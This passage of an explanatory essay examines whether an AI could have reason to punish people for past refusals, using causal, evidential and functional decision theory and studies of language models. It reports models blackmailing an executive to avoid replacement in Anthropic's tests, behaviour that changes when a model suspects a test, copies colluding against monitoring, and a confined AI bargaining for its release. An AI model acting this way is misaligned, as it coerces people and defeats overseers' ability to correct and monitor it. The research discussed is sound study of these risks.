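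Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of trials. The rate was 80 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. In these trials, the model faced both replacement and a conflict between the executive's plans and a goal in its instructions. Some models also resorted to blackmail when they faced only one of these. Instructions not to use personal information as leverage reduced the rate but did not eliminate it.

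The rates describe one contrived situation. Anthropic told the model about both the affair and the shutdown, and left it few other ways to prevent the shutdown. In related tests before the release of Claude Opus 4, the model usually tried milder methods first when it had them, such as sending pleas to decision-makers. Anthropic knew of no case of a model blackmailing anyone in real use.

Models may behave differently if they suspect a test. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether the situation was real. The model used blackmail in 55 per cent of trials when it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent when it concluded that it was a test. This counts against the idea that the model was just playing along with an obvious fiction, though a model's stated reasoning is imperfect evidence of why it acted.

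According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has had a perfect score on this evaluation, meaning that it never resorted to blackmail. The company changed its training partly in response to the earlier results, so some of the improvement is probably real. But the scenario is now famous, and recent models are good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to use to recognise tests, its misbehaviour increased somewhat. These scores also do not show how other companies' models would behave, or how any model would behave in a situation nobody has thought to test.

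The blackmail has the same structure as Ann's threat to let the lane go. The executive reads the message and can still cancel the shutdown, so the threat can work by ordinary causation. Anthropic measured how often models made the threat. A model that his company had already replaced would gain nothing by having the affair revealed, but the executive might give in if he thought there was even a modest chance that it would be.

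An AI in 2060 that learned of a plan to shut it down the following week could not change who had helped in 2030, but it could still threaten the people about to decide. A fixed future would not make that threat pointless, because the threat could still influence their decision, just as calling a doctor can still help a patient recover.

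## Which AIs would have a reason to punish the past: theory and tests since 2010

Under any decision theory, an AI might gain something by threatening people over a shutdown planned for next week. But only some decision theories could give an AI a reason to punish people in 2060 for refusing to help in 2030. Nobody knows which theory an advanced AI would follow. It might keep the one it started with or replace it, or training might give it one that nobody chose.

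### Three AIs and one past refusal

In a hypothetical case, three AIs each learn in 2060 that 40 of the hundred people helped and 60 refused. As in the first section's example, punishing all 60 would lose the AI 60 units of value. The first AI has always followed CDT. The second started with CDT and rewrote its own decision rule as soon as it was running. The third has been updateless from the start, so it follows whichever policy looked best before it knew anything about 2030.

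| The AI's rule | People who refused in 2030 | People who refuse in 2070, after reading its rule |
|---|---|---|
| CDT throughout | Spares them | Spares them, unless punishing them would deter others later |
| CDT until 2060, then a new rule | Spares them | Punishes them, if the threat was worth making |
| Updateless from the start | Punishes them only if people in 2030 could predict it well enough | Punishes them, if the threat was worth making |

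In the earlier version of this example, "well enough" meant being right more than about 73 per cent of the time. The AI that rewrites itself is the odd one because it treats the two groups differently even though they did the same thing.

### How a CDT agent rewrites itself

Suppose this AI starts running in January 2060. It expects someone to read its code in 2065 and then offer it the two boxes of Newcomb's problem in 2070. It could reason as follows.

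1. If it still follows CDT in 2070, it will take both boxes.
2. The predictor will see this in the code in 2065 and will almost certainly leave the opaque box empty. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the AI can expect $11,000.
3. If the AI changes its code now, so that it will take only the opaque box, the predictor will read the changed code. The AI can then expect $990,000.
4. Changing the code would cause the predictor to put the million in the box, so CDT favours the change.

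Suppose another predictor read the original code in 2059 and filled the boxes then, but will also make the offer in 2070. Nothing the AI does in 2060 can affect what is in that opaque box, so taking both boxes is still $1,000 better. The AI therefore gives itself a rule to take one box from anyone who read its code after the change, and both boxes from anyone who read it before.

The same goes for threats. Suppose the AI will want help with a new project in 2070, the first section's figures apply, and people will read the AI's code before deciding. If the code commits the AI to punishing those who refuse, 40 people help and the AI gets 140. Otherwise 10 help and it gets 50. The commitment causes the extra help, so CDT favours adopting it in 2060, unless people have firmly resolved never to give in to threats. Extending the commitment to the 60 people who refused in 2030 would lose the AI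 another 60 and gain it nothing, since nobody in 2030 could read code the AI wrote thirty years later.

The AI also would not later extend its rule to correlations from before 2060, because it would judge any further change by its current rule, which gives those correlations no weight.

### Whether an AI would become updateless anyway

One participant in Horosphere's 2026 thread thought that a superintelligence would come to use something like timeless decision theory, whatever theory it started with, because timeless decision theory is useful for almost any goal. Another replied that it is useful in this way only for deals that start after the moment of deciding. In the respondent's view, an agent that starts with causal decision theory wants to become one that considers acausal deals, but it believes that incentives extend into the future and not into the past.

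The first participant then suggested that an AI would already have learned timeless decision theory by the time it became superintelligent, and would have no reason to go back. The respondent answered that learning about a theory doesn't make an agent follow it, just as a historian can know about Stoicism without being a Stoic.

The participant also suggested that a superintelligence using CDT might notice that blackmailing the past would increase the proportion of possible worlds in which it exists. But a CDT agent chooses by what its act would cause in its own world, where it already exists, not by that proportion. The participant compared these possible worlds to the branches of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which a superintelligence would surely take into account. The respondent thought the two were different, and this seems right. All the branches are real on that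 interpretation, whereas a world in which the AI never existed because it would have been too lenient is only something that might have happened.

The respondent conceded that some conceivable agents would reason as the basilisk does, be highly effective and approve of their own way of reasoning. The respondent claimed only that an AI would not become such an agent by default, without someone building that reasoning into it.

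This is less reassuring than it sounds because of how language models are trained. Developers train a model on a lot of human writing and then reward some of its answers over others, rather than writing a decision rule into it, so the result could be updateless even if nobody intended it. The argument about rewriting does not rule this out, because it applies only to an AI that starts with CDT.

### Functional decision theory

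Functional decision theory (FDT), which replaced timeless decision theory, is a developed proposal for a rule of this kind. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) hold that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" As in timeless decision theory, the agent considers the results of its own act and of any prediction that used the same function.

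In Newcomb's problem, FDT favours taking one box, as EDT does. In the example of the gene that causes both heart disease and a liking for coffee, FDT favours drinking the coffee, as CDT does, because the gene's effect on the heart doesn't depend on anyone's decision.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does better than both CDT and EDT in Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a woman stranded in the desert and will take her to the city only if he thinks she will pay him $10,000 on arrival. Suppose he reads people perfectly and she values her life at $1 million. Once she is in the city, paying can only lose her money, so CDT and ordinary EDT both favour keeping it. The driver foresees this and leaves her behind. If she follows FDT, she will pay, so he takes her, and she is $990,000 better off than if he had left her.

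An AI that punished bystanders in 2060 would be acting like the hitchhiker who pays after she has had her ride. It would already have people's help, and it would give something up to punish because its readiness to do so had led them to help. But nobody in 2030 can meet the AI and judge what it will do, as the driver can with the hitchhiker.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) reports that FDT performed well when agents following FDT, CDT and EDT competed in a simulation of evolution. The outcome of such a contest depends heavily on which problems the agents face, because FDT has an advantage over CDT only where someone else's behaviour depends on how the agent decides.

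The philosopher William MacAskill objects that followers of FDT pass up guaranteed payoffs. The hitchhiker at the cash machine is certain that she is in the city and could keep her $10,000. Soares replies that this treats an impossible outcome as available. If the driver reads her accurately, she can't both refuse to pay and be in the city, so when she imagines refusing, she should imagine herself still in the desert. If he has read her wrongly, every theory favours keeping the money, so any disagreement must be about the case where he has read her correctly.

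A critic can answer that she is plainly in the city and that nothing she does at the cash machine could change that. Soares accepts this as a valid objection to his position, though he disagrees with it. FDT's corresponding claim about the AI is that if it spared the bystanders, fewer than 40 people would have helped, even though its records name all 40. Anyone who finds that claim absurd has good reason to reject FDT as a guide to punishing, and even those who accept it still have to show that the 40 correctly predicted what the AI would do.

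It is also unclear how to work out what would have happened if a function had given a different output, a problem Soares lists among the missing pieces of the theory. A function's outputs are mathematical facts, like the fact that 7 does not divide 1,331, and are the same in every possible situation. Lewis's method of finding the most similar possible situation doesn't help, because there is no possible situation in which the output is different.

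It is also unclear when two minds are computing the same function. Soares thinks the part they share can be small. Someone might easily predict that you will take one box without knowing what you would draw on a blank sheet of paper. This supports Horosphere's view that people would not have to understand most of a superintelligence to predict one of its decisions. But a person who follows a short argument for punishing bystanders may not have computed what the AI computes, since the AI might consider many things she has not thought of.

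### When the other side's choice depends on yours

Soares argues that agents following FDT cooperate only when the other side's choice really depends on theirs, although people who know a little about FDT often expect such agents to be kind to one another, and perhaps to humans. In his simplest example, a variant of Newcomb's problem, someone fills the opaque box regardless of what she expects the agent to do, so an agent following FDT takes both boxes. In the standard problem, it takes one box even if the predictor is hardly better than chance, because the contents depend at least slightly on its decision.

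Likewise, in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, a follower of FDT defects and, with the first section's payoffs, gets 15 instead of 10. It might behave differently if it also expected to meet other opponents. Suppose 10 per cent of opponents are rocks and the rest cooperate only with agents who would cooperate with everyone, including rocks. An agent that always defects can expect 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.4, while one that always cooperates gets 10.

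Soares's main example is a confined AI that offers people half the universe in return for its release. If they let it out on a hunch that it has a 50 per cent chance of keeping its word, an AI that plans to cheat them also gets out, and it ends up with twice as much as an honest one. The AI has a reason to keep its word only if people would have kept this particular AI locked up had it planned to cheat. It isn't enough for people to be better than chance at telling good AIs from bad ones in general.

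The same condition applies to a threat, because an AI has no reason to punish if a bluff would have worked as well. Soares adds that anyone who could inspect an AI well enough to know it would keep a bargain could probably build one that did good things without a bargain. By the same reasoning, builders who understood an AI well enough for its threat to work on them could probably build one that threatened nobody. This option would not help a bystander who understood the design but had no say in it.

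Like Yudkowsky, Soares thinks that such an agent would refuse to give in to threats. To influence it, someone would have to carry out a threat even when certain that the threat had no effect. He calls this a fairly strong guess, since it depends on which other agents exist, as the decision about the rock did. But an agent that never gives in to threats might still threaten people who do.

### Norms against threats

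Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that there may be broad agreement against that kind of conduct. He thinks people who think about acausal trade pay too much attention to bargains with a single imagined partner, who might treat them badly, and should instead ask which norms nearly all reasoning beings would accept, even if they never meet. He calls the result "acausal normalcy". His best candidates are norms about respecting boundaries, such as getting people's consent before entering their home or, on a larger scale, their planet. Punishing people who never agreed to a demand would be hard to reconcile with such norms.

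Critch relies partly on Payor's lemma, a result in logic about how agents can settle on a norm without simulating one another forever. Let *x* mean "everyone keeps the norm" and □*x* mean that *x* is provable. The lemma assumes that everyone will keep the norm if they can prove that a proof of *x* would guarantee *x*, which is written □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*.

1. If *x* is true, then so is "□*x* → *x*", by ordinary logic.
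2. So if *x* is provable, "□*x* → *x*" is provable too: □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*).
3. By assumption, □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*.
4. From lines 2 and 3, □*x* → *x*.
5. Line 4 now has a proof, so □(□*x* → *x*).
6. From lines 3 and 5, *x*.

The proof works for any norm, including "everyone obeys the strongest agent", as long as the agents are disposed to obey it on the same condition. The case against threats therefore depends on Critch's judgement about which norms would appeal to almost everyone. He strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey such norms.

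One commenter thought that differences in power would cause problems for cooperation. A weak agent would gladly cooperate to avoid destruction, but one that knew it was the strongest would gain little from cooperating. Agents may be unsure of their relative strength, which makes cooperation more attractive, but the commenter saw no reason why this should exactly cancel the advantage of power. The commenter also wondered whether the norms might favour helping powerful beings come into existence, since such beings generally want to exist, and if so, which ones. This idea is close to the basilisk and has the same problem of rival AIs.

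Another commenter doubted that proofs could replace simulations. Without simulations, an agent could cooperate only with other agents that it can prove will cooperate if it does, and there may be few of these.

### What language models say about Newcomb's problem

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of Newcomb-like problems that lets researchers compare these theories with the answers of actual AI systems. Some questions test whether a model knows what CDT or EDT recommends in a given case, and others ask what the model itself would do where the two disagree. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 uses this dataset. According to Anthropic, Oesterheld and colleagues found that models that knew more about decision theory also tended to side with EDT. Anthropic found the same among its own recent models, and both knowledge and agreement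 with EDT increased when a model did more computing before it answered.

Anthropic is interested in how AIs might deal with copies of themselves. Models that lean towards evidential decision theory (EDT) might cooperate with their copies without communicating, which could make it unsafe to use one copy to monitor another.

In a later analysis by members of the team behind the dataset, the correlation between knowledge and rejecting CDT was 0.97 among Anthropic's models but only about 0.55 among OpenAI's. They did not know why. One suggestion was that Anthropic's training data contains more text from LessWrong or from writers it influenced, in which case the models may partly be repeating views from that text.

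Agreement with EDT is also the wrong measure for the basilisk, which requires an updateless AI. The dataset has few questions on which EDT and updateless reasoning give different answers. The team tested Claude Opus 4.7 and found 17 questions on which the model did not fully agree with EDT, but only 2 of them clearly distinguished ordinary EDT from updateless reasoning.

Models often endorse the theories that matter here. When researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory they preferred, each chose FDT 100 times out of 100. Yet in another test, Fable took both boxes in Newcomb's problem, contrary to FDT, and took only one after the tester told it to ignore what philosophers think and decide for itself. A stated preference for FDT is good evidence that a model knows the theory and considers it a respectable answer, but much weaker evidence that the model would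 apply it when it had something to lose.

### What they do in games

A choice in a game is slightly better evidence than an opinion. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-round prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and collected ten choices at each score.

When the instructions did not mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. Six of the nine models always defected at a similarity score of 0, reached full cooperation between 60 and 80, and always cooperated at 100. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score and tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker even at a score of 100, as a follower of CDT would. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of trials at a score of 80, but its cooperation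 fell to zero at higher scores.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated largely for their own benefit, since they seldom mentioned the two players' combined payoff. Some took the score as the probability that the other player would make the same move, but they disagreed about what the other player would do otherwise. With the first section's payoffs, a player who assumes that the other will otherwise defect should cooperate if the score is above 10 per cent, while one who assumes that the other will otherwise make the opposite move should cooperate only if it is above the earlier threshold of 62.5 per cent.

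Kundu and colleagues also found that some models cooperated after being told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise, and some models cooperated less when the instructions described differences between the players instead of similarities. An agent that cared only about real correlations would not behave this way.

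These players also chose without knowing the other's move, whereas the AI of 2060 would already know who had refused. The models had nothing at stake, and Anthropic's blackmail tests suggested that a model may act differently when it believes a situation is real.

### What training rewards

Anthropic mentions an argument that reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, could push models towards CDT because it selects actions that cause high reward. An experiment on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, supports this. Researchers had the model play a prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator lost 1 point and the defector gained 2. They took 16 attempts at a time, scored each by its average result against the other 15, and strengthened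 those that scored above the group's average.

Suppose 12 of the 16 attempts cooperate. Each cooperator meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, so it averages (11 − 4) ÷ 15, or about 0.47. Each defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, so it averages 24 ÷ 15 = 1.6. Defectors score above the group average of 0.75, so the training strengthens defection, although every attempt would have scored 1 if all 16 had cooperated. Scoring attempts this way holds the other players' moves fixed, just as comparing the figures within a row holds people's expectations fixed in the fixed-future argument.

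After 70 steps of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to call CDT the correct theory. On 130 questions from Oesterheld and colleagues' dataset, 24 answers changed from EDT to CDT and 2 changed the other way. The researchers designed the training to make the effect easy to observe, and they think it very unlikely that a company would train a model on exactly this game. But the result suggests that a model's opinions about decision theory are partly connected to what it has learned to do.

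If ordinary training had the same effect on an advanced AI, it would start out much like the AI that rewrites itself in 2060. It might learn to threaten people who could read its code, but it would have no reason to punish anyone for refusing in 2030.

A more direct test would let a model choose a policy while other players tried to predict that policy and decided whether to help. The model would then learn that one player had refused, and could give up some of its own payoff to penalise that player, with no further rounds to play. A model that did so without a taste for revenge would be showing the kind of reasoning that the basilisk needs. Neither the dataset nor the games include such a test.
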